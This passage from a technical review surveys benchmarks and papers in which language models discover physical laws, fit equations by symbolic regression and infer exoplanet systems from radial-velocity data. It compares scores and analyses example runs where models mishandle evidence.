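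In runs by GPT-5.4-mini, the best law scored on average 0.14 higher than the law the model submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Several models had about equally good best laws but quite different final scores, so the weaker ones were worse at choosing which law to submit. Some gap is unavoidable, because picking the best of many laws with hindsight favors laws that scored well by luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why models with similar best laws had such different final scores.

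Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly on 118 problems and had the same model choose among its own final laws. Going from 5 runs to 20 raised the score of the best available law by 4.5 points, but raised the score of the law it chose by less than 2 points. In groups of five, 60% of the chosen laws were inferior to another law in the group, which was at least as good in both predictive fit and meeting the problem's scientific requirements, and better in one of them. Python can compute how well each candidate fits the data that produced it, but choosing well requires held-out data or a judgement about which law makes physical sense.

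### Evidence that models collect and don't use

Language models also fail to use evidence in tasks that don't involve invented laws of physics. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific settings, ranging from routine molecular simulations to working out the structure of an unknown compound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of the runs by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or judgement, and linked the steps that depended on one another.

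In 68% of these runs, at least one piece of evidence had no link to any later step. In 53%, the model stated a hypothesis it never tested. Contrary evidence led to a new hypothesis in only 26% of runs, and several independent tests bore on the same hypothesis in only 7%.

One run shows a cognitive error in Yu and colleagues' sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown compound was a certain isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal for six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal for three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester, explaining that simulations can have errors. In another run, a tool returned a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one. The model barely used the list and tried guesses one by one.

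The 68% figure is less serious than it sounds because a run counts if it contains even one unused result, so long runs with many tool calls are more likely to count. The rate was highest in routine workflows (82%), where a model may reasonably ignore some output, and lowest in settings that called for testing hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three models, made the most tool calls and had a rate of 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The low rate of revision is harder to discount, though a model whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The labels seem reliable, since human experts agreed with 95.7% of them on a sample of 25 runs, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

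Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around a model can't repair these habits. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, and the software for only 1.5%. But they compared just two simple loops, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. EpiCompass intervenes much more deeply, and it reduced errors. Its results still fit the view that the model matters more, because Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5% in the plain loop, higher than either Gemini model scored with EpiCompass.

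In a related experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues showed how strongly earlier mistakes can affect a model by starting new runs from the recorded steps of old ones. In the settings that depended on testing hypotheses, starting from the first one or two steps of a successful run didn't help, and only a nearly complete run did. When the model started from the late steps of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less. This supports hiding the earlier conversation, as Mandve and Fernando's new prompt does, though their trials didn't test that part separately.

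Labelled runs show what a model wrote, which may not be what determined its answer. A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. According to *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents analysing biological data often kept their original answers after the researchers had changed the data so that those answers no longer held. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy by the usual count, but only 41% when an answer also had to follow the evidence. Hiding the gene names made the agents more responsive to reversed data, so they could analyse the data but had relied on what they already knew about the genes. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that had only a planning step, which went from hypotheses to tests to results to new hypotheses without stating a belief and revising it.

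## Equations from a fixed table of data

Often the data are already in a table and nobody can take more measurements. Finding an equation that predicts one column from the others is called symbolic regression. It is harder than least-squares fitting because the functional form is unknown, but it doesn't involve choosing experiments, which complicated NewtonBench. The model has to propose a form, find its constants and decide when to stop.

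Conventional programs do all of this without any knowledge of the subject. PySR, one of the most widely used, represents an equation as a tree of operators, variables and constants. It keeps populations of these trees, randomly changes and recombines them, fits their constants and favours short equations with small errors. A language model can draw on facts such as that springs pull back and populations level off, so it might find a plausible form sooner. Several groups have tried to combine language models with conventional programs, but they disagree about how much the model should do.

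### A Python function with open constants

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, had a model write the forms and left the constants to an optimiser. One of their test problems is an invented oscillator with position x and velocity v, whose acceleration is F·sin(ωt) − αv³ − βxv − δx·e^(γx). A model could propose this form as follows:

```python
def equation(x, t, v, params):
    drive = params[0] * np.sin(params[1] * t)
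    damping = params[2] * v**3 + params[3] * x * v
    spring = params[4] * x * np.exp(params[5] * x)
    return drive - damping - spring
```

The search then runs in a loop:

1. The model reads a short description of the problem and two earlier functions, and writes four new ones.
2. An optimiser finds the constants for each function, usually by BFGS, a general-purpose method for non-linear fits. The software drops functions that crash or take longer than 30 seconds.
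3. The software scores each fitted function by its mean squared error and stores those that improve on the best so far.
4. It picks two stored functions for the next prompt, favouring high scores and short programs. Ten separate collections develop side by side, so that one early success doesn't take over the search.

The model has no tool for examining the data. It learns about them only through the functions that return in the next prompt.

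To measure each part's contribution, Shojaee and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on this oscillator, with GPT-3.5 as the model. They used the normalised mean squared error, which is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect equation scores 0, and one that always predicts the mean scores 1. The full loop had an error of 2.1 × 10^−7. When the model had to write the constants itself, the error rose to 0.378, about 1.8 million times as high. The error was 0.101 with the optimiser but no refinement from round to round.

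The evidence comes from only one problem and one old model, but there is a simple reason to expect a large effect. If ω is 5% too high, sin(ωt) is half a cycle out of step after ten cycles, and a correct form then scores as badly as a wrong one. Without a fit, the score is a poor measure of the form, and the next round builds on the wrong examples.

### Problems that a model can't recite

The usual test for symbolic regression consists of about 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which language models have almost certainly been trained on. LLM-SR reached a low error on these equations in fewer than 20 rounds, which looks more like recall than search.

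*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore contains 239 new problems in two sets. The first set has 111 problems that rearrange the Feynman equations. For example, the energy of an oscillator, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², becomes a problem in which E is an input and the task is to find ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²). Swapping variables gave 471 candidates. The team dropped 53 that had no algebraic solution and 307 that were much more complex than the originals, so that any extra difficulty would come from the unfamiliar form and not from length.

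The second set has 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and each problem adds invented terms to familiar ones. In one, the rate of a chemical reaction is −kA² + k_z·A²/(βA⁴ + 1), where A is a concentration. The first term is textbook kinetics and the second is invented. GPT-4o suggested the terms and checked that the combination was new, a numerical solver confirmed that each equation had a solution, and two experts reviewed the results. For problems that unfold over time, the last tenth of the time span is a test outside the range of the data.

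In 2025 the best method found the correct form of 31.5% of the rearranged equations. The paper's best result on the invented equations, 28.1%, covers only materials science. The best scores in chemistry and physics were 11.1% and 9.9%.

Equations with invented terms guard against recall better than rearranged ones. Given the description without the data, GPT-4o-mini still found 7.2% of the rearranged equations, but none of those with invented terms outside physics. Another group left the rearranged set out of its tests because its method reached a small error on nearly half of those problems in the first round. That doesn't prove recall, since many of the equations may just be short, and PySR, which isn't trained on text, can solve more than a third of them alone.

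### An agent that may look at the data

In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), who dropped the rearranged set, gave the model much more freedom than LLM-SR does. Their agent has two tools, both built on a Python interpreter. The data analyser runs any code the model writes on the data, except plots. The equation evaluator takes a function with up to ten open constants, fits the constants by BFGS and returns the error. The agent decides which tool to call and when. It works for up to 40 rounds of at most 25 turns, and each new round starts with the best three equations so far.

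Xia and colleagues discarded the worst 5% of test predictions and counted a problem as solved if all the rest were within 1% of the true value. The table gives the share of problems solved in the invented set, which has 129 problems by their count.

| Model | LLM-SR | SR-Scientist | SR-Scientist without the data analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 63.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.1% | 49.1% | 41.1% |
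| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.9% | 48.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.3% | 42.6% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.6% | 32.3% | – |

In the last column, the agent kept the fitting tool but could not run its own code, which makes the column a useful test of the interpreter. GPT-OSS-120B lost 28 points and GLM-4.5-Air lost less than 2. The Qwen and GLM models used about a fifth of their calls for analysis, mostly to compute averages and correlations. The two GPT-OSS models tended to examine residuals, and GPT-OSS-120B also worked out some constants itself before submitting an equation. For Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-4.5-Air, being able to build on earlier equations mattered more than running code. Without the record of those equations, they scored 35.7% and 37.2%.

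An analysis can be useful even if the model misreads part of it. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B had Python print the correlations of an oscillator's acceleration with position, time and velocity, which were −0.99, −0.01 and 0.01. The model misread the output as showing a strong correlation with time as well as position. The error did no harm in this run, because the model then reasoned that a spring pulls back in proportion to position and tried a linear function of position.

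### Training the agent

Xia and colleagues also trained Qwen3-Coder-30B by reinforcement learning on 1,024 problems of the same kind. The reward depends on the average percentage error s of the best equation in an attempt:

R = (log 100 − log s) / (log 100 − log 0.1), limited to values between 0 and 1

An error of 100% earns nothing, 10% earns a third of the full reward, 1% earns two thirds, and 0.1% or less earns all of it. The agent therefore gets credit for partial progress, which it wouldn't get from a reward of 1 or −1 for a final answer. With this reward, the share of solved problems rose from 32.3% to 40.9%, compared with 37.2% for a cruder reward with five steps.

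Training also helped three other Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the two smaller ones did worse as free agents than in LLM-SR's fixed loop. Qwen3-8B solved 22.5% in the fixed loop, 15.5% as a free agent and 20.9% as a trained one, and Qwen3-14B followed the same pattern. In NewtonBench, the weaker models were the ones that gained from an interpreter, because it gave them arithmetic they lacked. Here both methods include the optimiser, and the agent must also plan its own search.

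The reward doesn't depend on the form of the equation, and most of the forms were wrong. SR-Scientist's symbolic accuracy, the share of problems where it found the true equation, was 7.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and 7.8% at best, compared with 4.7% to 5.4% for LLM-SR and 4.7% for PySR. These percentages correspond to six to ten problems. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 82 problems by the 1% standard but found the true equation for nine, so roughly nine in ten of its accurate equations had the wrong form.

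PySR's 29.5% by the 1% standard is also too low a baseline, because Xia and colleagues limited PySR to 100,000 candidate equations per problem. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reran the comparison without this limit, because the limit stops PySR within the first of its 125 planned iterations.

### Leaving the search to other software

Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026), in *Think like a Scientist*, argue that language models left to analyze data freely often get no further than basic statistics. They instruct the model in their system, KeplerAgent, to use Python only for a first look at the data. Dedicated programs do the rest. One looks for symmetries, checking, for example, whether a law stays the same when the variables rotate into each other. Another, PySINDy, fits a weighted sum of terms from a preset list and pushes most of the weights to zero. For more complicated forms, the agent runs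 PySR, usually with a template. For example, if the effect of x₃ seems separate from that of x₁ and x₂, the model can restrict PySR to equations of the form f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃).

With GPT-4o-mini, KeplerAgent found the right form for 35.1% of the 111 rearranged equations in one run. PySR alone, with a broad standard set-up, found 37.8%, and LLM-SR found 31.5%. KeplerAgent was faster than PySR, taking about 4 minutes per problem instead of 41. Keeping the best of three runs raised KeplerAgent's result to 42.3%, but the team chose the best run by its error on the test data, which a scientist would not have.

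KeplerAgent did much better on ten systems of two linked differential equations, where it found 75% of the 20 equations, against 40% for PySR and 30% for LLM-SR. With added noise, the scores fell to 45%, 15% and 10%. Knowledge of a symmetry should help most with such systems. But the team gave PySR and LLM-SR each equation as a separate task, so only KeplerAgent could use what one equation implied about the other. The team also didn't test KeplerAgent without the symmetry program or without Python, so the source of the gain is unclear. The results of Xia and colleagues support the team's criticism of free analysis for GLM-4.5-Air but contradict it for GPT-OSS-120B.

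### A model that only steers

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, compared several divisions of labour. In the one they recommend, GPT-5.1 chooses which variables and operators PySR may use, which combinations of variables to add as new columns and how complex the equations may become, but it never writes an equation itself. PySR searches within these limits, and fixed numerical criteria determine which results count as good. The model then reads a summary and sets new limits, up to ten times.

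The test consisted of 74 of the Feynman equations. The measure, ACC0.1, is the share of test predictions that lie within 10% of the true value, averaged over the equations. It is more lenient than the standard Xia and colleagues used, and it doesn't test whether an equation has the right form.

| Work done by the language model | ACC0.1 | Tokens per equation |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the limits of PySR's search | 0.958 | 91,000 |
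| Sets the limits and judges the results | 0.952 | 103,000 |
| None (PySR alone) | 0.922 | 0 |
| Writes the equations, an optimiser fits them | 0.892 | 450,000 |
| Runs the whole search (LLM-SR) | 0.892 | 2.2 million |
| Runs the whole search (DrSR, a related method) | 0.665 | 2.8 million |

The steering model used 4.1% as many tokens as LLM-SR, because a list of operators is much shorter than a series of Python functions. The token count doesn't include the computing time of PySR, which may run ten searches per equation.

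The differences in accuracy are less certain. The lead over PySR alone is 0.036, which is only about one standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent, because results vary so much between equations. Both methods were tested on the same equations, so comparing them equation by equation would be more sensitive, but Xie and colleagues don't report that comparison. The lead over the version that writes equations is nearly two standard errors. That lead is also surprising, since a model that has seen Feynman's equations in training should do best when it can write them down.

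Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of steering to a smaller search. With K allowed operators and formulas of length L, the number of possible forms grows roughly as K^L, so halving the operators for formulas of length 10 cuts the number by a factor of about 1,000. But the model may exclude something the true equation needs. If it leaves out sine, PySR can't find a law that contains it. The risk is greater when the model writes the forms itself, because the search then covers only the few it proposes.

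They also applied the method to 124 lithium-ion batteries. From 41 of them, with 43 more to guide the search, it derived a formula for the number of charging cycles a battery lasts:

log₁₀(life) = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|

Here d measures how far the discharge curve shifts between cycles 10 and 100. The formula consists of two straight lines that meet at d = 0.0411, with slopes of −14.0 and −5.1. On 40 batteries held back for testing, the formula's typical error was about 20% of the lifetime. Xie and colleagues interpret the kink as the boundary between mild and severe wear. No known equation exists to check this interpretation against, and two straight lines could also reasonably approximate a smooth curve.

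### Dividing the work

The case for leaving constants to an optimiser is the strongest, and the choice of optimiser also matters. In *STRIDE*, Su, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that plain BFGS can make a good equation form score badly, probably because it ends in a local minimum. Their method separates the constants that multiply a term from those inside a power, sine or exponential. It searches only over the constants inside and calculates the best multipliers directly, as the grid search for an unknown exponent did with k. On the two invented oscillators, going back to plain BFGS reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the system. Outside the range of the data, the share of predictions within 0.1% of the true value fell from 100% to 69.6% on one oscillator and 58.7% on the other.

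Su and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 20 of the hardest problems with invented terms, counting a problem as solved if the equation was within 10% at every test point. Their method solved 14, LLM-SR nine and SR-Scientist eight. With the older Claude 3 Haiku, SR-Scientist did better than LLM-SR, so the lead that Xia and colleagues reported for SR-Scientist may not hold for every model.

It is less clear whether the model or a search program should produce the forms. The table gives the normalised errors that Shojaee and colleagues (2024) and Su and colleagues (2026) measured for PySR and LLM-SR on the same four problems.

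| Problem | PySR, 2024 | LLM-SR with GPT-3.5, 2024 | PySR, 2026 | LLM-SR with GPT-5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator 1 | 9 × 10^−4 | 4.7 × 10^−7 | 4.7 × 10^−5 | 1.6 × 10^−7 |
| Oscillator 2 | 2 × 10^−4 | 2.1 × 10^−7 | 1.1 × 10^−9 | 1.9 × 10^−6 |
| Bacterial growth | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.865 |
| Stretching of aluminium | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.019 |

LLM-SR won on all four problems in 2024 and on two in 2026. PySR's error on the second oscillator fell by a factor of about 180,000 between the two comparisons. PySR contains no language model that could have improved in between, so its better results must come mainly from its settings or from differences in the data. Because a steering model adjusts these settings, the improvement supports the approach of Xie and colleagues, but it also means that a comparison with badly configured PySR proves little.

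That caution applies to the best evidence on the other side. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on proposing and revising equations for oscillators and similar systems. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 kept lowering the error over hundreds of rounds and clearly beat PySR, especially outside the range of the data. The study used only one search method for the models.

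GPT-5.1's failure on bacterial growth suggests that a model should not write the forms of the equations when the correct one departs from the standard formula. The standard formula for growth multiplies separate factors for population, food, temperature and acidity, but Shojaee and colleagues had replaced the usual temperature and acidity factors with invented ones. Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did badly on this problem when it wrote the equations, though it was almost perfect on more familiar problems. A model's knowledge of the subject is still useful. In 2024, LLM-SR with the open model Mixtral had an error of 0.004 on growth data outside the original range, compared with 1.01 for PySR. PySR's equation fitted the original data reasonably well but did no better than a constant outside that range.

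Combining a language model with PySR seems to work best on the rearranged equations. *InsightSR* (2026), which uses a model to narrow PySR's search, made accurate predictions for 80.2% of them, compared with an earlier best of 50.5%. It also used a newer model than the earlier method, so the combination may account for only part of the gain.

Xie and colleagues also want the final choice among equations to rest on fixed numerical criteria, but their own results support this only weakly. When GPT-5.1 judged the results instead, accuracy on the Feynman equations fell by 0.006, far less than chance variation. GPT-5.1 did choose badly on the second oscillator, where several candidates had almost the same error. Numerical criteria can also fail, since they would have accepted most of the accurate but wrong equations that SR-Scientist found.

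## Noisy observations: good fits and wrong systems

When every reading contains noise, even the true law doesn't fit the data exactly, and a wrong law that fits about as well can be mistaken for it. Two benchmarks from spring 2026 therefore give an agent separate scores for how well its model fits or predicts the data and for whether it has identified the system that produced them. One covers planets around other stars, and the other covers simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces.

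### A planet in a star's motion

A planet makes its star move in a small orbit around their common centre of mass. As the star approaches Earth and then recedes, its light shifts slightly towards blue and then red. Astronomers convert this shift into a speed along the line of sight, the radial velocity. The planet orbiting 51 Pegasi, the first that astronomers found around a Sun-like star, changes its star's radial velocity by up to 56 metres per second in either direction. The three small planets of HD 20794 each cause changes of less than one metre per second, slower than walking pace.

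The effects of several planets add up:

v(t) = v₁(t) + v₂(t) + … + γ + noise

γ is the star's own steady speed. Each planet's curve has five unknowns: its period P, its amplitude K, its eccentricity e (how elongated the orbit is), the orientation of the orbit and the planet's position at the first observation. The curve is a sine wave if the orbit is circular and becomes lopsided if the orbit is elongated.

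Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STARGAZER*, gave agents 120 data sets of this kind, 100 of them simulated and 20 from real stars. The simulated stars have one to four planets and 30 to 100 readings at irregular times. An agent has a Python session and a form for submitting a planetary system. The usual analysis goes like this:

1. Compute a periodogram, which fits a sine wave at each of thousands of trial periods and records how much of the variation it accounts for.
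2. Take the strongest period as a starting value and fit a full orbit by least squares.
3. Subtract that orbit and compute a periodogram of the residuals. A strong peak suggests another planet, and a new fit then adjusts all the orbits together.
4. Stop when another planet no longer justifies its five extra parameters, for example by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

The last two steps can go wrong because different systems produce similar curves. For small eccentricities, one planet's curve is approximately

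v ≈ K·[cos(M + ω) + e·cos(2M + ω)]

where M is an angle that grows steadily with time and ω gives the orbit's orientation. The second term looks like another planet with half the period and amplitude eK. With K = 30 m/s and e = 0.25 that imaginary planet has an amplitude of 7.5 m/s. Only terms of order e²K, here about 2 m/s, distinguish one elongated orbit from two circular ones. *Three new exoplanet systems from the Dispersed Matter Planet Project* (2026) describes how astronomers avoid the bias of adding planets one at a time. Their software treats the number of planets as one more unknown and estimates it together with the orbits.

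### Two criteria for the fit and two for the planets

An agent solves a task only if a submission meets all four criteria:

- **Residuals.** The typical residual is at most 1.5 times the median measurement error.
- **Comparison with a flat line.** The submitted model has a better BIC than a constant speed.
- **Orbits.** Software pairs submitted planets with true ones and computes a distance d for each pair from the differences in velocity curve, period, amplitude and eccentricity. The score is the average of e^(−d), minus 0.25 for every planet too many or too few, and must reach 0.8.
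- **Number of planets.** It must be right.

A submission with one planet missing scores at most 0.75 on orbits, so the last criterion never decides a result alone.

The fit criteria are lenient. A missing planet of amplitude K adds about K²/2 to the mean squared residual, so with measurement error σ, a model can omit a planet with an amplitude of up to 1.58σ and still pass the residual test. The data would often reveal such a planet. With 80 readings, including one at that limit would lower chi-squared by about 100, while the BIC penalty for its five parameters is only 5·ln 80 ≈ 22. The flat-line test can't detect the omission because it doesn't compare the model with one that has an extra planet. A high pass rate on these two criteria therefore shows little more than that an agent found the main signal.

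### Eight agents and a conventional program

Liu and colleagues ran eight models three times on each task. They also ran two programs that don't use a language model. One automates the four steps above, and the other uses a fuller Bayesian calculation to compare different numbers of planets. The table gives the share of simulated tasks solved.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 95.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
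| Bayesian program | 95.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0% | 30.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7% | 33.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 5.8% |
| o3-mini | 40.0% | 24.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 0.8% |

No agent matched the conventional program on easy tasks, although the program uses only methods that an agent could call from Python. The program rarely finds more than one planet, which explains why it does much worse on the other tasks.

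Agents failed many easy tasks for reasons other than wrong orbits. GPT-5.2 got the orbits right in 86% of its submissions on easy tasks but solved only 40% of those tasks, so it must have submitted nothing in about half of its runs. Each run on a hard task was limited to 900,000 tokens, 25 minutes and ten submissions, and easier tasks had limits of the same kinds. Most models finished fewer than 6% of their hard runs before reaching a limit.

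The gap between fitting the observations and finding the correct system is clearest in the submissions on hard tasks. These percentages cover only tasks on which the model submitted something.

| Model | Better than a flat line | Small residuals | Right orbits | Right number of planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 11.9% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 86.7% | 3.1% | 58.2% |
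| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93.3% | 84.4% | 0.0% | 25.6% |

At every difficulty, each of the eight models had an average pass rate above 70% on the two fit criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the best fits but was the worst at counting the planets. GPT-5.2 and Gemini usually got the number of planets right but the orbits wrong. The small percentages aren't very reliable, because GPT-5-mini is reported to have solved 2.5% of the hard tasks even though none of its submissions had the right orbits, which is contradictory.

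Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents optimise within one hypothesis instead of searching among physically plausible ones. That fits the table, but the hard tasks are also difficult in themselves. The simulated readings cover only two to four periods of the innermost planet, so an outer planet may not complete a single orbit. The team removed tasks whose data could not determine the answer, but doesn't report how many of the remaining ones a human specialist could solve in 25 minutes.

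### A run that added a planet and one that didn't

In one medium task, a star has planets with periods of 31.2 and 117.6 days, and the 75 readings span only 106.7 days. GPT-5.2 found the strongest period at about 105 days. It then fitted a full orbit and got a period of 300 days, the maximum it had allowed, with a typical residual of 9.2 m/s, nearly nine times the noise. It took this as a sign that the fit was wrong, searched the residuals, and found a second signal at 31 days. Fitting both planets together gave periods of 116.6 and 31.1 days and a residual of 1.13 m/s. GPT-5.2 submitted once, passed, and used 68,000 tokens.

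GPT-5-mini attempted a hard task with 43 readings and three planets with periods of 76, 112 and 167 days, each about one and a half times the one before. It found two planets with periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days and a residual of 1.08 m/s, compared with measurement noise of 0.93 m/s. It filled in the form incorrectly in its first two submissions, and both failed even the residual test. The third was filled in correctly, and the evaluator reported that the fit was good but that the orbits and the number of planets were wrong. GPT-5-mini then resubmitted the same two planets four times, tried one planet, changed some details and used up its ten submissions without ever trying three planets. The run used 730,000 tokens.

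The two periods lie within 0.3% and 1.5% of two true periods, so GPT-5-mini probably found two of the three planets. Their fitted orbits probably absorbed the third planet's signal, which would distort their shapes and explain the low orbit score. Liu and colleagues instead describe the two periods as aliases, false periods that arise from the combination of real signals.

Python could have revealed the missing planet. The two-planet fit has a chi-squared of about (1.08/0.93)² × 43 = 58. A correct three-planet model has 16 parameters, so its chi-squared should be near 43 − 16 = 27. That improvement of about 31 exceeds the BIC penalty of 5·ln 43 ≈ 19. The comparison takes one more fit, but Python runs it only if the language model requests it. The three-planet fit may also need many starting points, since planets with such period ratios create many local minima.

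GPT-5-mini failed even after the evaluator reported that the number of planets was wrong. Astronomers get no such hint, so in this respect the test is easier than research.

### Twenty real stars

None of the eight models solved any of the 20 real tasks in three runs each. Every submission fit the data better than a flat line, 40% had small residuals and 27% had the right number of planets, but none had the right orbits. Liu and colleagues had removed the names of the stars and instruments. They took the correct answers from published papers and recovered the same values when they refitted the data.

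The closest attempts got the periods right and the amplitudes wrong. For the three planets of HD 69830, GPT-5.2 submitted amplitudes of 8.30, 7.23 and 2.87 m/s, while the published ones are 3.51, 2.66 and 2.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave essentially the same wrong answer. Three models are unlikely to make the same error by chance. They may all have made the same mistake in converting a fitted curve into the quantities required on the form, in which case the score of zero is partly due to the form rather than the astronomy.

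One system, GJ 876, tests whether an agent notices that the whole method fails. Its planets pull on one another too strongly for separate orbits to be added together. Several agents saw that a signal at about 61 days left a persistent residual at about 30 days, and some mentioned interactions between the planets, but all of them kept fitting separate orbits.

Astronomers solved all these systems, so Liu and colleagues see the result as a gap between the agents and human researchers. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the astronomers weren't limited to minutes as the agents were.

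### Written advice

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the eight models, solve easy tasks, and condensed its successful runs into written advice on five topics: false periods, a global search for starting values, when to add a planet, when to submit, and how to state a planet's position at the first observation. (GPT-5-mini had wasted its first submission on that last point.)

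| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% → 100% | 35.0% → 56.7% | 5.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0% → 74.6% | 30.8% → 53.2% | 4.2% → 25.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7% → 90.0% | 33.6% → 35.8% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.7% → 48.3% | 25.0% → 23.3% | 1.6% → 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to efficiency, since more runs submitted an answer before reaching the limits, and they stress that the advice doesn't repair physical reasoning. Their figures support a more favourable reading for the two stronger models. Among Gemini's submissions on medium tasks, the share with the right orbits rose from 39% to 82%, which faster work alone would not produce. With the advice, both models also clearly beat the conventional program on medium and hard tasks. Some of the gap between fitting the data and identifying the system was therefore due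 to procedure, as in Mandve and Fernando's experiments with altered laws.

### Worlds with unfamiliar forces

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents agents with 22 simulated two-dimensional worlds and asks them to find the laws of motion in each. Some worlds change how a force weakens with distance. Others contain invisible particles, several kinds of particle that look alike, a constant drift in one direction or a force that periodically reverses. An agent chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure their positions. The measurements have about 5% noise, and the agent has up to 16 rounds.

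The agent may also propose a law as a Python function with open constants. A routine then fits the constants to all the data by least squares and returns the result as text in the next round. The agent decides whether to use it.

At the end, the agent submits a Python function and a short written explanation. The function must predict the paths of new particles with a normalised error below 0.1, where 1 corresponds to the natural spread of the paths. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation from 0 to 1 against a rubric that the team wrote for each world, and the agent needs at least 0.9. The agent passes a world only if both the function and the explanation succeed in the same attempt. Eleven models made five attempts at each world, and two did far better than the rest.

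| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised prediction error | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Explanation score | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| Worlds passed, one attempt | 26.4% | 21.7% |
| Worlds passed within three attempts | 43.1% | 30.8% |
| Worlds passed within five attempts | 50.0% | 36.4% |

GPT-5.5 predicted five times more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7, but it passed eight worlds and Claude passed 11. The best of the other models passed two. The difference in prediction is larger than its uncertainty, but the difference in explanation could easily be chance, since the single-attempt rates correspond to 29 and 24 passes in 110 runs. The results show that GPT-5.5 was not the better explainer, but they hardly establish that it was the worse one. The judge comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.7, though Wiemann and colleagues point out that it rated GPT-5.5 higher in the runs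 with fewer rounds, which counts against a simple bias.

The explanation score can also penalise a correct law. In one world, the force follows from a field equation called a fractional Laplacian, which in two dimensions gives a force proportional to 1/r^(3 − 2α), where α is a constant of the world. The open model Qwen3.5-397B submitted an inverse-square law with a constant of 0.16. Its error was 0.0005, but the judge gave it half marks because it missed the fractional equation. When α = 1/2, that equation gives exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159. The published description doesn't state α, but the constants match so closely that the model probably found the right force and just didn't name the equation behind it.

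A clearer case of a wrong system comes from a world with a screened force, which falls off exponentially at long range. DeepSeek-R1 submitted a power law, k/r^1.5. Its fitted law is within about 20% of the true force between r = 1 and r = 2, but at r = 8 it gives roughly seven times the true force.

### More rounds and chosen experiments

Wiemann and colleagues repeated the test with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds. GPT-5.5 was far ahead in both explanation and prediction at the three lower limits. Raising the limit beyond four rounds did not improve its explanations or pass rate, but its prediction error kept falling. Claude Opus 4.7 started lower and improved on all three measures each time the limit rose, but it did not overtake GPT-5.5 in explanation until the limit was 16.

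They interpret this to mean that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants. This resembles Zheng and colleagues' account of strong models with Python on altered laws. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 quickly solves the worlds it can solve, and extra data then sharpen the constants without suggesting a new kind of law.

In another comparison, the software placed the test particles at random, and the agent still analysed the results and proposed laws. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments, and Claude Opus 4.7 improved more. Choosing made little difference for the open models, so they either chose poorly or couldn't use what they measured.

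Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 show how much the choice of measurement times can matter. In both, the hidden force reverses periodically. In one run, the model noticed that the particles' speeds rose and fell, measured over longer times, confirmed the periodic pattern with a fit and found the law. In the other, it guessed a steady 1/r force from the first moments of motion, then measured over ever shorter times, where the force hardly changes and the guess looks right. Its one request for a fit returned an error, and it submitted the steady law with most of its rounds unused. More accurate arithmetic would not have helped, because the data it had collected agreed with its law.

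### Why runs failed

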